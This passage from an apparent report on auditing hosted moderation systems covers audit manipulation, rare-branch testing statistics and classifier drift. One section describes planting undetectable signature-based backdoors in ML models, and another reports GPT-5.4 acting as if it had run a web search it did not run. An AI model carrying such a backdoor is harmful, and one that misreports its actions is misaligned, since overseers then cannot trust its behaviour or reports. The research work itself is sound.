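Using a new account for each input removes this problem if the system treats the accounts as unrelated. But accounts may differ in age or in how they were opened, so researchers who use several should assign inputs to them at random. Otherwise, a difference between accounts could be mistaken for a difference between inputs. The provider may also link the accounts, as Makowski and Pöhn suspected Facebook had done with theirs, and a flag on one could then affect another.

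When new accounts are scarce, testers can check whether earlier messages affect later ones by changing the order. Half the accounts send message X first and half send message Y first. If the result for X depends on its position, an earlier message has probably affected a later one. If position makes no difference, as when researchers shuffled unrelated messages on Twitch, the testers have ruled out only the kind of effect they tested for.

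A test can erase the information the tester is trying to find. Suppose a system stores only the type of an account's last borderline message, and holds the next borderline message for review if it is the same type. The tester doesn't know whether the account's record says "insult", "spam" or nothing, and sends an insult. If the system holds it, the record said "insult". If not, the record said "spam" or was empty, but the system has now replaced it with "insult", so no further test on that account can show which. Similarly, if the tester sends spam first and the system doesn't hold it, they can't find out whether the record said "insult" or was empty.

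Moore proved in the same paper that, for some machines, any two possible starting states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment can tell all of them apart. With two accounts in the same state, the tester could send an insult from one and spam from the other.

### The bouncer problem

The tests so far assume that the provider treats a tester like anyone else and gives honest answers. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, asked what a user can learn if the provider lies about its reasons. They compared such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes. Someone refused for wearing white shoes can confirm that their shoes are white and that they did not get in, but not that everyone else with white shoes is refused.

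A dishonest provider could do the same with software. It could make its real decision using any information it likes, then construct a second rule that uses only acceptable information and gives the same answer for this user, and present that rule as the explanation. For a refusal, even a rule that refuses exactly this person and accepts everyone else would work, though it would make a strange explanation. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on acceptable information give the required answer for any one person, so the provider has many to choose from. Le Merrer and Trédan concluded that a user with a single decision and explanation can't detect the lie.

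If two people match on every acceptable feature but get different answers, the decision must depend on something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They proved that every provider that uses a hidden feature in this way has at least one such pair, but finding it is difficult.

They tested this on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They trained 30 neural networks to predict credit risk and treated four of the 24 features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature in the data), age, and being a foreign worker. They then replaced these features in one customer's profile with another customer's and checked whether the prediction changed.

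| Features replaced | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% |
| Age | 1.40% |
| Employment | 1.86% |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% |
| All four | 4.25% |

If the pairs are independent, a user needs about 107 of them for a 99% chance of catching a network that uses all four features, and about 1,700 to catch one that uses only sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 160 and 2,555. A research team with permission to test could collect that many pairs, but someone with one rejected application could not.

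Suppose a site says it removed a post because it contained a link, but leaves up an identical post from another user. This incoherent pair of decisions proves that the stated reason is incomplete, but not that anyone lied or discriminated. A stateful system may also have considered the first user's earlier violations, and the site may have given only the most obvious part of the explanation.

### Audits that a provider can recognise

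A provider could also change the decisions themselves when it knows an auditor is watching. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines audit manipulation as changing the answers given to a regulator but not those given to other users. One of its examples is a social media company that uses a more lenient moderation model during a fairness audit and then returns to a stricter, possibly biased one.

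A provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 200 posts by members of one group and 200 by members of another, and accepts a difference of up to five percentage points in the share removed. The system removes 42 posts from the first group and 30 from the second, which is 21% and 15%. If the provider restores two of the 42, the difference falls from six points to five and the system passes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If d is the true difference, ε the accepted one and n the number of posts in the smaller group, the provider must change at least (d − ε) × n answers, rounded up.

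An auditor can include some check posts to which it already knows the system's real answers, perhaps because ordinary users have sent them. If the provider changes m of N answers, there are k check posts, and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check post, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qm/N)ᵏ

Cheating requires changing only a few answers, which makes it both easy to do and hard to detect. If two of 400 answers are changed and q = 0.8, the chance of detection is 2% with five check posts and 18% with 50.

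Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which posts the auditor will use. The provider first commits to answers for a much larger set of posts. The auditor then reads some of those answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. To be fairly sure of passing, the provider must therefore improve its answers across the whole set.

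In calculations based on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But for HateDay, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, the chance stayed very small even with 50 check posts. The smaller language group made up only 8% of the posts, and the difference to be hidden was tiny. The calculations may be optimistic, because the formula for the larger set gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a provider might need fewer.

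Another approach is to compare the system's answers with those an honest provider would probably give. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this can't work if the provider knows exactly what the auditor expects, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible, as long as any such answers exist. A public collection of labelled posts is therefore a poor test of honesty, since the provider can see it too.

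It can help if the auditor labels some posts, keeps the labels secret, and becomes suspicious when the provider's answers disagree with too many of them. Suppose an honest system would disagree with 10% of the labels and the auditor tolerates 15%. A dishonest provider can then change another 5% of its answers from right to wrong without being caught. With a tolerance of 11%, it can change fewer answers, but an honest provider with a slightly unusual policy could look dishonest. The theory assumes that an honest system always stays within the tolerance, which is hard to guarantee for hate speech because human annotators often disagree about what counts.

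In 2024, Godinot and colleagues studied audits in which the provider answers truthfully but may later switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They proved that if the provider's models can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than choosing them at random. Random queries still give a good estimate of how the system treated each group at the time of the audit, but they can't guarantee how a replacement will treat people the auditor didn't ask about.

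### Deception or ordinary abuse detection

Unusual test results do not necessarily mean that the provider is dishonest. Moderation systems look for spam and fake accounts, and research can resemble both, which may be why Twitch banned the accounts used to audit it. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that ordinary limits on the number of requests can also protect a lying provider, because users need many requests to find an incoherent pair.

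The distinction is whether the provider reacts to what testers do or to who they are. In an invented experiment, researchers with the provider's permission send the same 100 posts from ordinary accounts and from accounts the provider knows belong to auditors, at two different speeds. The table gives the number of posts blocked under two possible explanations:

| | Ordinary account, slow | Ordinary account, fast | Auditor's account, slow | Auditor's account, fast |
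|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse detection | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Special treatment of auditors | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If only the speed matters, the fast results are a poor guide to what most users experience, but the provider has not singled out the auditors. The provider has singled them out if only the type of account matters, though its motive may still be innocent. For example, it might openly exempt researchers from some filters so that they can do their work.

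The best-documented dispute of this kind again involves Meta. Japanese regulators were using its Ad Library, a public database of ads, to search for scams. According to documents reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted ads that appeared fraudulent. They wrote that the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

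Meta said this was not misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Godinot and colleagues treat the case as manipulation, because Meta cleaned up what the regulators were likely to see instead of filtering scams systematically. Both descriptions can be true, since the search results could be accurate for those keywords and still give a false impression of how many scams remained under others. A random sample of all ads would have been harder to prepare for, because Meta could not have known which ads the regulators would see.

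## Why tests miss rarely triggered branches

A random sample is hard for a provider to prepare for, but it contains few of the unusual cases that trigger some parts of a decision rule. If a system applies an extra check to accounts less than a day old, a tester who uses only older accounts will never trigger it and won't learn from the results that it exists.

### Coverage without the code

Programmers judge how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests have run. If a moderation program has 40 branches and the tests run 30 of them, coverage is 75%. A programmer with the code can use a standard tool to get the total number of branches, the number run, and a list of the ten the tests missed.

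An outsider can't see how many branches the moderation system has. The visible results also don't show which branches have run, because several can end in the same action. A post might be removed by a blocklist, a classifier or a rule for new accounts, so thirty removed posts could have gone through thirty branches or just one.

Even with the code, a programmer can't always tell how much the tests have missed, because some branches can never run. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that nobody can establish how much of a nontrivial program is reachable. A programmer whose coverage is stuck at 60% may have missed a lot, or may already have run everything that can run.

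### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a branch runs on a share p of all inputs, and a tester sends n independent inputs drawn at random from the same traffic. Each input misses the branch with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The Twitch audit used about 107,000 comments. If one post in 100,000 triggers a branch, a random sample of that size has a 34% chance of missing it. On a site with 100 million posts a day, the same branch would run about 1,000 times a day.

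| Branch runs on | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 10,000 tests | Missed by 107,000 tests | Missed by 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 34% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Rates this low are normal for harmful content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a large part of ChatGPT's real traffic, about 63 in 100,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 contained disallowed harassment and about 5 in 100,000 contained disallowed extremist material. A random sample of 300 of these replies would have an 83% chance of containing no disallowed harassment.

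A tester who has seen no triggers in n random tests can use the formula to find an upper limit on the trigger rate p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 random tests trigger nothing, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a rate of 1% or higher would produce such a run at most 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a trigger, and no number of tests can lower it to zero.

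The rule of three also works only if the tester would recognise a single trigger. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Under the rule of three, they could have ruled out anything more common than about 0.0004%. They set their limit at about 0.003% because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, any of which they might miss. An outsider testing a moderation system could also overlook a single trigger, because one odd removal among thousands of posts can easily look like random variation.

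### Tests from the wrong traffic

Both calculations apply only to the traffic the tests are drawn from. The 34% figure is for a random sample of Twitch messages, whereas the auditors used research collections of hateful and harmless comments. Comments from those collections were probably more likely than random messages to trigger a branch for slurs and less likely to trigger one for spam or ticket fraud.

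The tests must also be independent. If a branch applies only to new accounts, no number of messages from a five-year-old account can trigger it. Sending 300 messages from one new account is better, but if the branch applies to only one new account in 50, those messages count as a single test because they all come from the same account.

A provider can at least sample its own traffic. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75, or 2.44 when the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. This is encouraging for outsiders, but WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI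 models and may represent other companies' traffic less well.

The researchers' forecast was much worse for cases where GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the live service, so even a good sample of inputs can give a bad estimate if the system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

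### What one-off results predict

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how common a particular unseen branch can be. A tester may also want to know how likely the next input is to reveal anything new. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on the German Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the method, but Good later forgot the details.

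The Good-Turing estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of results that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 random posts to a site and records what happens to each:

| Visible response | Posts |
|---|---|
| Published | 940 |
| Hidden | 50 |
| Held for review | 8 |
| Published with an age limit | 1 |
| Published with a link warning | 1 |

Two responses appeared only once in the 1,000 posts, so the estimated chance that the next post will get a response not seen before is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. This is reasonable because any of the posts could have come last, and its response would then have been new only if no other post had received it, which is true of two posts.

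If no response had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the list could still be incomplete. By the rule of three, a particular unseen response could have a rate of up to about 0.3%.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which tests a program automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists use the same statistics to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. Böhme treated each path through a program as a species and ran a popular fuzzing tool on libjpeg-turbo, software that reads image files. After 12 hours, the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 447/63,600,000, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

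A related formula estimates the total number of paths. If S is the number found so far and f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice, the total is about

S + f₁²/(2f₂)

At 12 hours, 70 paths had appeared twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370, and the tool had found 78% of that total. At 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. This was too low, since the tool had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, but it was close enough to show that the tool had already found most of the paths at 24 hours.

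Böhme's method requires that the chance of reaching each path stays about the same, that the same input always follows the same path, and that the tester can tell paths apart. Böhme's fuzzing tool did not fully meet the first condition, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that found something, but the estimates were still fairly accurate across six programs. They apply only to inputs that the tool can generate, so a branch that needs a larger file than the tool makes would not count as missing.

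The biggest difficulty in testing a hosted moderation system is telling its branches apart. The table of responses can show that the tester has probably seen most of the visible actions, but a single action such as "hidden" could come from one branch or twenty. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined Good-Turing method to estimate how many theorems language models know but have not yet mentioned. This works from outputs alone because a theorem is recognisable when a model mentions it, whereas a moderation flag doesn't normally identify the branch that produced it.

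It is also unclear how reliable these estimates are for large programs. Liyanage and colleagues plan to test 12 such methods on artificial programs whose reachable parts are known. They also plan to group results from real fuzzing runs into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 or 60 minutes. The interval length is arbitrary, so it should not change the estimated total much.

### Combinations of conditions

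Some branches run only when several conditions hold at once. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, but combinatorial testing can cover every small combination with far fewer tests. With three yes-or-no conditions, for example, there are eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | New account | Contains a link | Posted at night |
|---|---|---|---|
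| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Test 4 would trigger a branch for new accounts that post links, but no test would trigger one that also requires the post to appear at night.

The savings grow with the number of conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10²⁰ possible combinations. If no fault requires more than four particular values, the tester needs to cover only 48,450,000 sets of four. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no two covered the same set. The researchers thought 20,000 was a reasonable estimate in practice.

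Whether testing every pair of values is enough depends on how many conditions real faults require. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of every pair of values could have detected 97% of the software faults, and the most complicated fault required four conditions. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six.

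The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing all combinations of four to six values can provide very strong assurance but doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

This is good evidence about software faults but weaker evidence about moderation rules, because programmers usually create faults by accident, whereas a provider can deliberately write a rule with ten conditions. The studies also covered only failures that someone had noticed and reported, so they might have missed faults that required ten unusual conditions.

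Kuhn and colleagues also noted that combinatorial testing may work less well when the order of events matters, as in a stateful system, and that it needs each input to have few possible values. Testers therefore have to divide continuous quantities such as account age into groups. If a tester treats every account under a month old as "new" and tests only one that is two weeks old, the test will miss a branch for accounts under a day old.

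The login studies show how quickly the combinations multiply. Wiefling and colleagues listed 12 features that a login risk engine might use and tested the five that earlier research suggested were most important. The other seven included failed login attempts, typing and mouse movements, and whether the browser blocks ads. If each feature is either changed or unchanged, 12 features give 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 combinations with at least one change. The 31 combinations that the researchers tested are less than 1% of these. This is one reason the three services that never reacted may still have had a login check.

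Seven well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values for 12 yes-or-no signals, but they can miss a branch that is triggered only when three signals change together. For example, in the tests that went no further from Cologne than Frankfurt, Google asked for extra proof only when the researchers changed at least three features. A strong signal can also hide the effects of others. If a distant location always triggers a check, tests that include one can't show whether the other signals would have triggered it too.

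### A rule that fires on a single input

A rule is hardest to find by testing when only one exact combination of signals triggers it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that finding the one input out of 2ⁿ that triggers such a rule can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. With three yes-or-no signals, a tester could try seven of the eight combinations without a flag and would then know that the eighth is the trigger. With 12 signals, the search could take 4,095 queries, and with 30 it could take more than a billion.

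In Angluin's proof, an opponent who hasn't chosen the trigger in advance answers "no" to every query while at least two possible triggers remain. Each "no" eliminates only one candidate, so no order of queries can speed up the search. Bisection can't help, because a "no" doesn't show which half of the remaining candidates contains the trigger.

Angluin also shows that approximate success is much easier. If the tester can draw random examples and needs only a rule that is probably right about nearly all of them, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n instead of doubling with each extra signal. A tester who sees no flags in 300 random inputs can predict that the system never flags anything. By the rule of three, this prediction will be right at least 99% of the time, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for estimating how many ordinary posts will get through, but it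 is useless for finding the rare inputs that the system does flag.

A rule can be even harder to find if its author designs it to stay hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank checks the model on a sample of ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

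The backdoor can use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In outline, the model checks whether some details of the application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model. To find an input on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. The researchers proved that if the signature method is secure, no tester with realistic computing power can find such an input by querying the model. For some simpler kinds of model, they proved under other cryptographic assumptions that even a full description of the model and its training data would not reveal a backdoor.

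Their proof shows that a model can pass any practical number of black-box tests and still have hidden behaviour. The proof assumes a dishonest trainer who deliberately plants the behaviour, and it is not evidence that any moderation provider has done so.

### Looking in likely places

Most moderation rules are probably much easier to find than these worst cases, because providers write them to catch things that people do. A branch that responds to one combination in a billion would catch almost no spam or abuse. Someone who knows the subject can therefore guess where the branches probably are. Citizen Lab found many of WeChat's blocked combinations by testing phrases about events in the news.

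Guessing what to test also has limits. The auditors found Twitch's undocumented filter while testing something else, and would probably have missed it if they had sent only polite messages.

When testers choose posts that are likely to trigger a branch, their results also don't show how often it runs across the whole site. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 posts about an election and 20 trigger a warning. This shows that some branch exists and that it runs on about 2% of such posts. If election posts make up 0.1% of the site's traffic, they account for about two warnings in every 100,000 posts, and a random sample of 1,000 posts would almost certainly have contained no such warning. An outsider often has to guess the 0.1%, and any error in that guess carries over to the estimate of the overall rate.

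Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could use this kind of correction to estimate how often very rare failures occur. They note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single test can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply when they collected one reply to each, but 74% produced at least one when they collected 10,000.

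To reduce the number of samples needed, researchers altered the model internally to make harmful replies more common. They then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, for example, counts as a thousandth of a reply. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

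Someone testing a hosted system from outside can't alter the model or see these probabilities. They also can't use the method in Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which uses the model's internal activity to decide which partly written replies to continue. Searching for unusual inputs can fail too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, and so estimated their probability as zero.

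*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and replies to estimate the probability of unusually long replies, which waste computing power. The method sends a set of generated prompts, keeps those that produced the longest replies, and creates variations that produce replies at least as long. It then repeats these steps with a higher minimum length. If each round keeps the top tenth, for instance, a reply length reached after three rounds has a probability of about 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The researchers produced estimates with as few as 200 prompts.

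This works because length shows whether a prompt is getting closer to the target, whereas a yes-or-no flag is the same for an input that nearly triggers a branch and one that comes nowhere near it. The researchers also drew the prompts from an artificial distribution they had defined, and warned that their results are not "estimates of deployment prevalence".

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually got a refusal, and used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They assumed that both sets came from the same source. The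 method also needs a probability for each prompt that can vary between 0 and 1, but a moderation rule that always gives the same yes or no to the same post only provides probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

Some rare branches, such as police referrals like OpenAI's, are impractical to test. If a service with 500 million users made 200 referrals in a quarter, that would be one for every 2.5 million users, far too few to find by random sampling. Even a tester who knew exactly what kind of conversation leads to a referral couldn't responsibly stage that conversation, because a successful test would send the police after a nonexistent threat.

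## What happens when the provider updates the system

A correctly inferred threshold can be out of date a month later. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Google's login checks behaved differently in 2022 than in 2018, though the testers couldn't establish why. Providers update their systems in several ways that can be hard to tell apart from outside.

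### Four kinds of update

A provider can train a new classifier without changing the threshold, or change only the threshold. The provider can add a signal or a branch, such as an extra check on accounts less than a day old. It can also change its policy, the written rules about what counts as a violation.

The first two can change the flags in exactly the same way. In this invented example, the system originally flags comments that score at least 0.50:

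| Comment | Old model, threshold 0.50 | Old model, threshold 0.65 | New model, threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, no flag | 0.30, no flag | 0.22, no flag |
| B | 0.55, flag | 0.55, no flag | 0.41, no flag |
| C | 0.62, flag | 0.62, no flag | 0.47, no flag |
| D | 0.80, flag | 0.80, flag | 0.71, flag |

A caller who sees the scores can tell the two updates apart, because only the new model changes the scores. With only the flags, the caller can tell that the system has become more lenient on B and C, but not which update caused it.

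Raising a threshold can only remove flags, and lowering it can only add them. If some comments gain a flag after an update while others lose theirs, a change to a single threshold can't fully explain the difference.

In 2024, OpenAI added two categories to its moderation endpoint and replaced the classifier at the same time. Both categories cover advice on wrongdoing, one of them specifically wrongdoing that includes violence. The endpoint raises its overall flag when any category is flagged, so the new categories alone could only have added flags. Because the classifier changed too, a developer who compared only the overall flags before and after the upgrade couldn't have separated the two effects.

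A new policy may leave the software unchanged. OpenAI's new referral criteria, for example, were instructions for people. A provider can also relabel its training examples to fit a new policy and retrain the classifier on them, in which case outsiders see only a new model.

### Dated names and "latest" names

OpenAI says in its developer guide that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind the moderation endpoint, so customers whose own rules rely on the scores may need to choose new thresholds. Suppose a customer blocks images that score 0.30 or more for graphic violence, and this stops 2% of uploads. After an upgrade, the same threshold might stop 1% or 4%, and the customer would need labelled examples to tell whether the new rate is better or worse.

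When OpenAI launched the current model family, it said that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", but it gave no figures. Calibration could help keep scores consistent. If a score of 0.30 means a 30% chance of a violation under both the old model and the new one, a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms does not need to change. Individual comments may still cross the threshold, because the new model may give them different probabilities.

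Whether a customer notices an upgrade depends partly on the model name in its requests. A numbered or dated name, such as OpenAI's older `text-moderation-007`, is supposed to keep referring to one version. A "latest" name, such as `omni-moderation-latest`, moves to a new version when the provider releases one. OpenAI's data sheet for the current family uses a dated name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`. But the examples in the developer guide all use the "latest" name, and the sample result for the war-film frame includes only that name, so someone who saved only that result couldn't later tell which version produced the scores.

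A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, two of the four models audited in September 2025 had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth had the same name but gave significantly different results. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

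Facchini distinguishes two causes of such changes. In "version drift", the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In "product drift", the provider retires the model or points the model's name to a different one. Providers promised in their documents between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider did not keep to its notice period.

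### Perspective's changing scores

Among moderation systems, Perspective has the best-documented drift. It is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

Perspective became a standard research tool as well as a filter. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 140 used its scores to measure something else: 50 studied online discussion, 29 filtered training data for language models, and 61 evaluated such models. If Perspective's scores changed, the results of this research could change too.

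Jigsaw changed the Perspective model, often without telling users. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as silently retrained, with no complete list of changes and no way to request an earlier version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them. The researchers accept that Perspective needed updating because slurs and coded language change, but they object to the lack of a record.

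To measure the effect of the updates, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. This dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, which Perspective had first scored before September 2020. Researchers use the first part of each sentence as a prompt to test whether a language model continues it with something toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

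Many of the changes were corrections. The score for the harmless phrase "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new model also gave high scores to several prompts with obscene words that the old model had missed.

The scores for whole sentences show what this could do to a customer's threshold. The collection originally had about 25,000 sentences in each quarter of the scale:

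| Score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged half of these sentences in 2020 and a quarter in 2023. To keep flagging about half, a customer would have had to lower the threshold to about 0.25.

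The effect on ordinary comments was probably smaller. The collection's sentences were chosen by their old scores, so the top quarter included many that the old model had overrated. A new model with different weaknesses would score many of those lower even if it were no more lenient in general.

The updates also affected published comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how often they wrote toxic text. It scored each model's answers when it added the model, so different versions of Perspective had scored different models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the answers in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its answers were the same.

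Mixing old and new scores can also make a new method look better than it is. The original evaluation of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, compared it with older methods using scores that another team had published in 2021. After rescoring, UDDIA's toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked worse relative to the older methods than before. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain such a large change.

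They recommended that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore everything.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to a replacement. Customers who switch to another service will have to choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 there may mean something quite different.

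Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They advise other researchers to save their own scores before the closure, along with the date, the threshold and the version if they know it. The archive will let people compare a new classifier with Perspective as it was shortly before the closure, but it can't show how earlier versions would have scored the same texts, or how Perspective would have scored texts that nobody submitted before then.

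### Sending the same inputs again

A control set works for any moderation system that people can still query. The tester sends the same inputs at different times and compares the answers. Because the inputs are fixed, any difference must come from the system, the account or other test conditions, or random variation.

A tester can estimate the random variation by sending the whole set twice on the same day. Suppose the two runs of 1,000 posts differ on 20 answers, and a run six months later differs from the first on 60. Random variation would not normally produce that many differences, so the system has probably changed.

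Comparing overall accuracy is less sensitive, because two changes can cancel out. In this invented example, 100 of the 1,000 posts are violations:

| | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Harmless posts not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 30 | 70 | 830 |
| July | 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 |

The system classifies 900 posts correctly both times, but in July it misses 20 more violations and raises 20 fewer false alarms. A table like this, which counts each kind of right and wrong answer separately, is called a confusion matrix.

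*Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) used confusion matrices to measure how commercial machine-learning services from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft changed between spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset tested. IBM's speech recognition became seven points less accurate on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had started to mistake "four" for "five".

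The measured effect of an update could depend on the test set. Amazon's service for judging whether a text is positive or negative became more accurate on three collections of customer reviews but less accurate on film reviews. A tester with only one of these collections would have misjudged the update. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset of 1.76 million answers from such services between 2020 and 2022, shows that errors can also move from one type of input to another while overall accuracy stays steady.

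Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of queries by grouping the test inputs by correct answer and estimated difficulty, then sending more from the groups where the service's answers varied most. Their method needed less than half as many queries as random sampling for the same precision, and sometimes only a tenth.

For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week and asked chatbot models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the same pages every two weeks. They used the same version of each page throughout so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

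One study reported that the moderation endpoint stayed constant between public updates, while the chatbot models' refusals changed. But one of its tables lists 92 pages on which the endpoint gave different answers in different periods. This may be because the data included results from an older moderation model.

The changes in the chatbots were sometimes large in percentage terms but involved few pages. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20% because it refused two pages that it had previously repeated. GPT-4.1's rate for the same subject soon reached 30%.

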